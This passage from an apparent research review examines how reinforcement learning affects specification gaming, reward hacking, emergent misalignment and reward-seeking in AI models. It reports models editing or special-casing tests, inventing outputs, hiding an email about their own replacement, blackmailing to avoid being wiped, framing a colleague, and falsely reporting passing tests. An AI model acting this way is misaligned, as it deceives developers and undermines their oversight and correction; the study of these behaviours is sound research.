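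Model size can make up for some effects of reasoning training but not others. The effects also depended on the task. Thinking models recovered from errors at two to three times the rate of chat-tuned models on two benchmarks, but less often on a third, a logic test.

Size is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because a newer model can be much better than an older one of the same size. In Huang's emotional support study, a Qwen model's quality correlated more strongly with its generation (0.80) than with its number of parameters (0.57). But a new generation changes both the data and the training methods, so comparing generations still doesn't show whether the training method or greater capability is the cause.

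### Does reasoning training increase specification gaming?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes the most thorough use of before-and-after pairs so far. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
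| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Meeting a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Coding, hard | The same, with harder problems |
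| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, reward for misconduct | Picking a bad action because it earns more reward |

In the data entry task, for example, the agent had to summarize three articles and save the results, and it could read the script that would check them. The script checked only that there were three summaries of 200 to 500 characters each. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that an article was missing, read the script, and made up a summary of the right length.

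To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, the second in each pair being a further-trained version of the first. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. In every pair, the further-trained model gamed the task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

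The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair and at least 56% in each of the other three. The first OLMo model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Even in this pair, reinforcement learning wasn't the only difference, because the second model also received preference training.

Averaged across the pairs, gaming rose in all but one setting. It rose by 301% in the three settings that the researchers class as coding (which include data entry) and by 43% in the other five. The second model in each pair had trained on math and coding problems whose answers a program could check, so the data-similarity account would predict a larger increase in coding, but gaming also rose elsewhere. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that had earned reward in training and how much from a general style of reasoning.

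Capability may explain part of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in more complicated settings, such as data entry, and sometimes could not game them as a result. A model can therefore appear honest because it is not capable enough to game the task.

One could correct for differences in capability by telling each model to get the highest score by any means and measuring how often it games the task. Suppose a chat-tuned model games data entry in 10% of normal runs and 20% of runs when told to, while a reasoning model does so in 30% and 60%. The reasoning model's normal rate is three times as high, but both models game the task half as often as they can. The study didn't include this correction. Capability is less likely to explain the results in the multiple-choice settings, because gaming them takes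 almost no skill.

More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. With more effort, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more invalid sales, while the two Claude models recorded fewer. The Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other effort level.

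Among the commercial models, Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Since these are all reasoning models, much of the variation must come from something other than whether a model had reasoning training. The cause could be the quality of the training tasks, or later training against cheating, but developers don't publish enough detail to check.

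The study also has few long tasks, so it is mostly evidence about reasoning training rather than long-horizon reinforcement learning.

### Is more gaming a sign of consistency?

A higher exploit rate doesn't by itself show that a model is more consistent. Suppose one model games 40% of runs in each of the eight settings, while a second games every run in the three coding settings and 4% of runs in the other five. Both average 40%. But someone who predicted that the second model would always game a run to get a high score would be right in the coding settings and wrong in 96% of runs in the other five.

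The measured increase somewhat resembles the second model's pattern, because it was much larger in coding than in other settings. The settings with the most gaming also differed from model to model. A single drive to score well might still produce this pattern if it competed with other training, such as training to be honest with customers, but the forecaster would then need to know about that training too.

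The settings test a good range of methods, since withholding a link, inventing a summary and hiding an email have little in common except that each may earn a better rating. A model that reliably did all three would be pursuing the same goal, a high score, consistently across contexts.

The email setting also includes a control. In half of the runs, the email recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant instead of the email assistant. A model that hides both kinds of email may just think the user doesn't need to see advertisements, so the researchers count as gaming only the extra times it hides the one about its own replacement.

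Some of the other settings are more ambiguous. The sales prompt makes meeting the quota the agent's top priority and tells it only to "avoid" discounts over 10%. An agent that records a sale with a larger discount may have interpreted its instructions as allowing it. When the researchers explicitly told models not to record invalid sales, the rate of invalid sales fell to nearly zero.

A model with a low exploit rate can also behave very consistently. If it never games a task, a forecaster who assumes it will do what the user intended is right every time. If training raises its exploit rate to 50%, it becomes harder to predict, at least until the forecaster learns which situations lead it to cheat.

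Thaman's benchmark gives better evidence that models change their methods to reach the same end. When he blocked shortcuts by restricting file access and checking each step, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, but the models completed almost as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2%). In a separate test, he left the shortcuts open and made the honest route longer, and exploits rose in all 13 models. On average, the models seem to have reached the same result by whichever route was easier. This behavior fits either an agent whose goal is to complete the task or one whose goal is a high score.

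### Reinforcement learning can make answers more alike

Training can also make a model's behavior more repeatable without giving it any goal. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, and it tends to give the largest boost to the methods the model already uses most.

Suppose a model uses method A 40% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and both always give the right answer. The other 40% of the time, it uses a method that is always wrong. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model has a score for each method and calculates its probabilities from the scores. Each update changes a method's score in proportion to

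probability × (reward − average reward)

Consider a model that uses method A 40% of the time, method B 20% and a wrong method 40%, where A and B both give the right answer. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6. Each method's update is its share times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B. A gains twice as much as B, although B is just as good. If training continues in small steps until the model uses the wrong method 1% of the time, it will use A about 88% of the time and B about 11%. The chance that two runs use the same method rises from 36% to about 79%.

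Real training is more complicated but can have a similar effect. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures how varied the correct solutions of small Qwen 2.5 models are. In one model, reinforcement learning reduced variety on all six math benchmarks, and one measure of it fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems. The drop can't come just from the model making fewer mistakes, because these figures cover only correct solutions.

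A loss of variety can affect what a model achieves over many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem, so it is only weak evidence that the model lost any useful methods.

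Earlier training stages also narrow a model's answers, and reinforcement learning may not be the stage that narrows them most. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts from four successive versions of OLMo 2 7B. They measured how hard each response was for another language model to predict when given the others. Variety fell after imitation training, again after preference training and again after reinforcement learning.

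Karouzos's group analyzed 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in more detail, on 15 kinds of task. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The table shows how each training stage changed this variation, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
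| Chat-tuned | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate two other reasoning models, and reinforcement learning then restored a little. So reinforcement learning may not be the reason a released reasoning model gives very similar answers from run to run.

The models in the last row, trained with reinforcement learning alone, may have kept their variety because the training hardly changed them. They got between 50% and 61% of grade-school math problems right, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. Their results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning alone preserves variety. In the chat-tuned version, where answers to these problems were still fairly varied, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety.

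Some narrowing is improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of diversity remained when they looked only at correct answers. The share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, around 60% on math and less than 10% on one coding benchmark.

Many studies instead track entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with lower entropy tend to give less varied answers, but that performance can keep improving without entropy falling. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that falling entropy could mean that a model makes fewer errors, has dropped redundant wording or has lost good strategies, and that overall entropy can't show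 which of these has happened.

Most of these measurements come from short answers. In the reliability tests of agents, reasoning models weren't significantly more repeatable on customer-service tasks, so the narrowing may matter less when a task has many steps.

When narrowing does occur, it raises consistency across samples, but it could either help or hurt when circumstances change. Suppose method A in the example is blocked. If the model doesn't notice, it will try A and fail in 88% of runs, up from 40% before training. If it notices and chooses among the remaining methods in the same proportions as before the block, it will pick the working method about 92% of the time, up from 33% before training. The two cases look identical until the model's preferred method is blocked.

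## Does what reinforcement learning teaches carry over to unlike situations?

Suppose reinforcement learning has rewarded the refund agent for admitting when its tests fail, and it now reports honestly on coding tasks. The company then has it answer customers' questions about product safety. If training made the model honest in general, it should also admit what it doesn't know about the products. But training may have taught it only what to write after a failed test, in which case its record in coding is little evidence of how it will answer customers.

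Attributing goals to an AI system requires that trained behavior carry over to unlike situations, while the data-similarity account predicts that it will fade as situations become less like the training. Researchers have tested this by rewarding a disposition in one kind of task and looking for it in others, and the results so far are mixed.

### Good behavior in chats, bad behavior with tools

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents. In one, an agent learns from company emails that a man named Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of how the company dealt with the problem.

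In the longer version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think such behavior came largely from the pretrained model, and that training failed to discourage it rather than accidentally rewarding it. The vast majority of Anthropic's training for good conduct in the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They suspect that the model treated the agentic dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

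In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the story named the AI Claude than when it gave the AI a random name. Renaming the AI changes neither its options nor their consequences, so a stable goal does not easily explain the difference.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between words and actions. Prompts that a model always refused in text-only chat led to violations once it had tools to carry them out. Sometimes it wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call as well.

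### Advice to users worked better than near-copies of the test

Kutasov's group first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the test. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which Sonnet 4 had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. This may be because the model had produced the transcripts itself, so the training mostly repeated what it already did.

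Even that small drop is uncertain. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a gap of 8.3 percentage points on this kind of test shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers measured the models together.

The next attempt had a much larger effect. The researchers generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just resisting the temptation, and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

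The researchers got the same result with 3 million tokens of ordinary chats, compared with 85 million in the set of near-copies. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI has no tools and nothing at stake. The quality of the advice mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

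The advice also improved behavior on a broader automated assessment more than the near-copies did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A near-zero rate on the original test was therefore weak evidence of how widely the improvement applied.

Most of these experiments used imitation. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but they don't give figures. In one reinforcement learning experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chats containing harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model's behavior in the agentic scenarios improved slightly faster than when it trained on the plain chats.

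The data-similarity account explains this last result well, since the tool descriptions made the training look more like the test. It explains the success of the advice less well, unless the similarity that matters is in the ethical reasoning rather than the situation. Someone asked in advance which training set was most similar to the test would probably have picked the near-copies.

Another method, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it. But that reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so it didn't conflict with what they had already learned.

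Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog reports new failures in other simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

### From health advice to honest code

OpenAI has the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach good conduct that carries over to unlike situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. Each conversation targeted one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, or willingness to accept correction and shutdown. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The assistant earns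 reward for withdrawing the claim and loses reward for inventing another source.

These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mix alone. The trait-trained model outperformed the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. On the 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points.

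The 12 training domains probably overlap somewhat with the tests, so the researchers trained another model whose 5% came only from health conversations and gave it 19 tests on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the training conversations, scores on health tests still improved.

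Another control kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. So the gains came from what the training rewarded, and practicing on difficult conversations wasn't enough.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, but the gains were very uneven. The score for avoiding cheating in code rose from 0.145 to 0.364, while the score on a test of scheming barely moved (0.549 to 0.551) and one for avoiding deception in written reasoning fell slightly. Refusing may have been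 the right response in many of the excluded cases, but on the scheming and deception tests the model seems to have learned mainly to refuse.

The coding result also depends on the measurement. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the baseline and the trait-trained model misbehaved at nearly the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%).

"Persistently" in the title refers to resistance to harmful steering, not persistence after a setback. The researchers tested this resistance in two ways, with different comparison models. First, they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score on five health tests fell by 0.251 in the baseline that had received equal training, but by only 0.119 in the trait-trained model.

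Jagadeesh's group then trained models to give bad medical advice, this time comparing the trait-trained model with one that hadn't yet had the reinforcement learning. Both models became much worse at health questions. On a set of general alignment questions, however, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. The group acknowledges that any long course of reinforcement learning might have this effect, whether or not it rewards good traits.

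### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Training a model on one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can also lead it to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that reinforcement learning could cause broader misbehavior without anyone intending to teach misconduct. The models first learned about ways to cheat, then trained in environments where cheating earned reward. At about the time they learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research.

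Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated the effect with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about exploits such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then tested these models in situations without any code. In one, the model is a trading assistant that could invent a securities violation by a human manager, knowing that its program will expand if one more manager is caught breaking the rules. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaving AIs. An automated auditor also probed the models in a wide range of conversations. Misbehavior rose as models learned to cheat, but didn't rise in training runs where they never learned to.

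Telling the models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the spread. They still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved much like models that had not learned to. Anthropic had found the same. However, according to Jose and Stastny, a team at the UK AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found less carryover in a smaller model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they rewarded for cheating in coding environments with tools. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new but similar problems, but only slightly on larger software repairs and on short writing tasks with a flawed grading rule. Egregious misbehavior in general stayed near zero. This model also cheated far less reliably than Llama did, which might be why less carried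 over.

Khursheed's group also tried to limit cheating. Before the reinforcement learning on coding, they trained versions of the model to follow a constitution that forbids gaming an evaluation. In one variation, they kept rewarding the models for following the constitution in chat questions, which made up about a quarter of the training, while the coding tasks still rewarded cheating. The models cheated on code as much as they did without the chat questions.

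This shows that a model can learn to respect a rule in conversation and break it when working with tools. But it's a harsh test of transfer, because the coding training directly rewarded breaking the rule. It doesn't show how far the chat training would have carried over to tool use without that opposing reward.

The constitutions also gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reasons, but this made little difference. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that good ethical reasoning mattered a lot. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution.

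### Comparing the results

The rows run roughly from the most similar training and test situations to the least similar.

| Study | Trained behavior | Test | How unlike | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Resisting temptation as an agent | New temptations as an agent | Hardly | Misbehavior fell from 22% to 15% |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Cheating on code with tools | New coding problems | Slightly | Cheating rose from 3% to 38% |
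| Khursheed and colleagues | Cheating on code with tools | Short writing tasks with flawed grading | Different task, same kind of misconduct | Cheating rose slightly |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advising users about dilemmas in chat | Temptations as an agent | Different format, related subject | Misbehavior fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Following rules in chat, including one against gaming | Coding tasks whose training rewarded cheating | Different format and subject | No reduction in cheating |
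| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Good conduct in health conversations | 19 tests on other subjects | Different subject, often different format | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average |
| Jose and Stastny | Cheating on code | Blackmail, framing a colleague, audits | Different subject and kind of misconduct | Misbehavior clearly rose |

The effects don't shrink toward the bottom of the table, as they should if transfer depended only on how alike two situations look. Their sizes aren't comparable, since the studies used different models, scales and amounts of training. But health advice and coding tests look about as unlike as any two situations here, so the data-similarity account can explain why one affected the other only through a less obvious kind of similarity.

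### A learned end or a learned character?

One explanation for broad transfer is that training gives a model an end, such as a high score or the user's real interests, which it then seeks in new situations. Another is that training changes the character the model acts as. If honesty and caution usually go together in the people and fictional characters that a model reads about in pretraining, rewarding one might strengthen the other. (The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a version of this idea.)

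The spread from cheating to framing a colleague fits a learned character better than a learned goal, because we might expect a character who cheats at work to do other dishonest things. A model whose only goal was to pass tests would have no reason to invent a securities violation, since the trading scenario contains no tests. The coding problems also never rewarded gaining influence, which counts against that broader goal as an explanation.

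The effect of giving permission supports the same conclusion. The models learned to cheat whether or not an added instruction called the cheating acceptable. If the reward had simply taught them to try to pass tests by any means, that instruction should have made little difference. But cheating with permission suggests a different character from cheating without it.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jose and Stastny invented a link between two traits. They trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing AIs that cheat on tests and also prefer consequentialist answers (ones that judge an act by its results) when asked about ethics. They then rewarded the model for cheating on coding tests. Afterwards it gave consequentialist answers much more often, though neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Passing coding tests doesn't require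 any view on ethics, so a goal learned from the tests would explain little of this result.

In a similar experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both identical training for good behavior. The models came to hold different values. What the later training rewarded or demonstrated can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

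Training on documents can't attach just any trait to any behavior, though. Jose and Stastny also wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting cheating as a useful service to developers. The model trained on them spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. They also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), where the benefits of documents about well-behaved AIs disappeared in more realistic tests or after reasoning training. A forecaster therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own description of its character.

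It is harder to tell whether the OpenAI health result reflects several traits or a single goal. Traits such as honesty and care would improve both medical advice and code, but so would the goal of giving people what they need, since a program that only appears to work doesn't help them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where an honest answer leaves the user worse off. The trait-trained model also refused more often in everyday chats (2.7% of the time, up from 1.5%). General caution perhaps explains this increase slightly better than a wish to help does.

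When an agent has to choose its method, a learned goal predicts its behavior better than a trait such as dishonesty does. The models in Thaman's benchmark took shortcuts more often when the honest route got longer, and knowing that a model is dishonest wouldn't tell a forecaster which route it will take. The transfer studies hardly test whether models have learned goals. They count how often a model blackmails an executive to avoid being wiped, for example, but not whether it would copy itself to another server if it had no compromising emails to use. A model that avoided being wiped by whatever method was available would be much better evidence of a learned goal than one that only ever used blackmail.

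Traits also seem to be only loosely related. Jagadeesh's group compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107, or 0.063 after adjusting for capability. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common. But even two tests of cheating, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, weren't strongly correlated.

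Some traits also survived training better than others in Khursheed's experiment. Besides the rule against gaming, the constitutions told the model to favor America and to prefer certain cheeses. Later reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for American companies, while the cheese preference mostly survived. One constitution justified the cheese rule by American interests. If a model had adopted those interests as its goal and chosen cheeses to serve them, it should have lost both preferences together. But no constitution consistently changed how well the preferences lasted.

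## What stays constant: the instruction, the score or a goal of the model's own?

An agent that behaves consistently could be pursuing any of at least three goals. It might be trying to complete the task its user assigned for this run, or to do whatever gets a high score. Or it might have a goal of its own that stays the same from one run to the next, whatever the user asks for.

In ordinary tasks, all three lead to the same behavior. Suppose the refund agent secretly wants as much software as possible to be written in its favorite programming language. It can't do much to further that goal if the company stops using it, so it has a reason to fix the function well. An agent that wants a high score will fix the function too, because the tests check it. Researchers can't distinguish these agents by a successful run, so they have to change the circumstances.

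| What the agent seeks | Instruction and score conflict | Nobody scores the work | The assigned task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned task | Follows the instruction | Works as before | Switches to the new task |
| A high score | Does what scores well | Unclear, but effort may fall | Switches if the new task is the one that counts |
| An end of its own | Does whichever serves that end | Serves that end more openly | Uses the new task to serve the same end |

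The bottom row is the hardest to test, because an agent with a long-term goal could imitate either of the other two for as long as doing so keeps it in use. The top two rows involve a slightly different kind of consistency, in which the agent seeks a different outcome with every assignment but decides which outcome to seek in the same way.

### When passing the tests means breaking the instructions

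Most of the experiments belong in the second column. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that no correct program could pass. In one version they changed a single expected value, such as a 2 to a 3, and in the other they added tests that contradicted the existing ones. They told the agent to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass means the agent broke these instructions.

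On real software repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The eight models tested averaged 38%. When the tests instead had a single altered value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

However, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on short algorithm problems with a single altered value. A forecaster who assumed it was seeking a high score would have been wrong about nearly all of these problems, and one who assumed it was trying to follow instructions would have been wrong about most of the software repairs. The models had tools for the repairs but not for the short problems. Adding tools to the short problems increased cheating for most models, which Zhong and colleagues suspect is because the models did most of their later training with tools. The data-similarity account would explain the difference similarly.

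The prompt's wording also made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. The loosest prompt asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated was arguably choosing between two conflicting instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time after the researchers removed the request to pass the tests.

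It's tempting to conclude that GPT-5 wants to follow instructions once they are clear enough. An agent that wanted only a high score might do the same, though, because an instruction to stop when a test is wrong is also a hint that stopping will score well. The same ambiguity affects another result. When the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. (Opus 4.1 changed much less.)

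GPT-5 and o3 varied more in how they got a pass than Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did, at least on this kind of task. They used four methods, each of which made up more than 14% of their cheating on the contradictory repairs: editing the tests, writing code that recognized a particular test, creating objects that counted as equal to anything, and counting how often a test had called a function so that the function could give two different answers to the same question. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly just edited the tests, so making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1.

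### Do stronger models side with the score more often?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning training may also be a cause, since it raised the rate of specification gaming in the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared.

More recent models still cheat on such tasks. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) altered the tests for software repairs in a similar way and report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of the repairs. In one case, an agent removed a security protection it had been explicitly told to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

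But some agents may not have noticed the conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether tasks and their tests were compatible, and took the majority of five verdicts. It missed 39.8% of the conflicts, even though finding them was its only job. If both figures describe the same tasks, then on at least 41% of them the model cheated and could also have spotted the conflict when asked, which is still a lot but about half the headline figure. An agent that works on a task for an hour may notice more than the judge did, because it also sees the test fail repeatedly.

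In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch, the rule was harder to misunderstand. The researchers told the models not to cheat but gave them internet access. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

Another benchmark seems to show the opposite trend. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build large programs, such as a database. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) by the gap between the two scores.

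However, the gap includes honest failures. An agent may sincerely try to build a working database and get each feature right, but fail to make them work together. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests, which is hard to see as a sincere attempt. The two benchmarks may not disagree. Passing an impossible test takes some skill, so weak models can look honest on ImpossibleBench, even though their honest failures can make them look dishonest on SpecBench.

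*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracked how often apparently successful runs on five sets of agent tasks involved cheating. The rates generally rose with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers treat this trend as a description of the releases, not a property of the models, because the rates also depend on how easy it is to cheat on each task. For example, they didn't standardize whether agents could access the internet or a project's history, where the real fix may be available.

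### One model, three time horizons

Measures of capability also depend on which goal is used to judge the model's behavior. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
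|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

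An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how we score cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks and solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if we count cheating as failure, 57% if we discard the cheating runs and 70% if we count cheating as success. The 40% figure measures how often the agent did the task as intended, and the 70% figure measures how often it got a passing result by any route.

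We can't tell from either figure how many tasks the agent could have solved honestly. It may have cheated on the 30 because it couldn't do them, or because cheating was quicker. This is a problem for Everitt's ratio and similar measures, because a cheating run looks like weak pursuit or low ability if researchers assume the agent seeks to do the task as intended, but like strong pursuit and high ability if they assume it seeks a pass.

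METR adds that cheating rates can depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task, so the three figures might be closer together under different instructions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Telling a model in the prompt that the grader likes a certain answer may reveal little, because the model can treat the statement as a test and do what it thinks the experimenter wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* avoids this by changing the model's beliefs through training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

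A late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one.

The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether the grader likes double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training. Its tendency to side with one of these other authorities over another stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, the second tendency should have risen about as much as the first.

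This result is stronger evidence than a high cheating rate that a model seeks a high score. We would not expect a model that had only learned a few tricks for passing tests to change its quotation marks when its beliefs about the grader changed. In this respect, the experiment resembles the devaluation test.

This evidence is limited because the checkpoints had no safety training and may behave quite differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something that may vary by context. A model might think about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training, for example, but not in ordinary chat.

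The method also can't show whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal by making further training less likely to change that goal. In either case, the model will act on its beliefs about the grader while it thinks a grader is watching. A model may even follow instructions as a way to score well. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that.

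### Which motives can training select?

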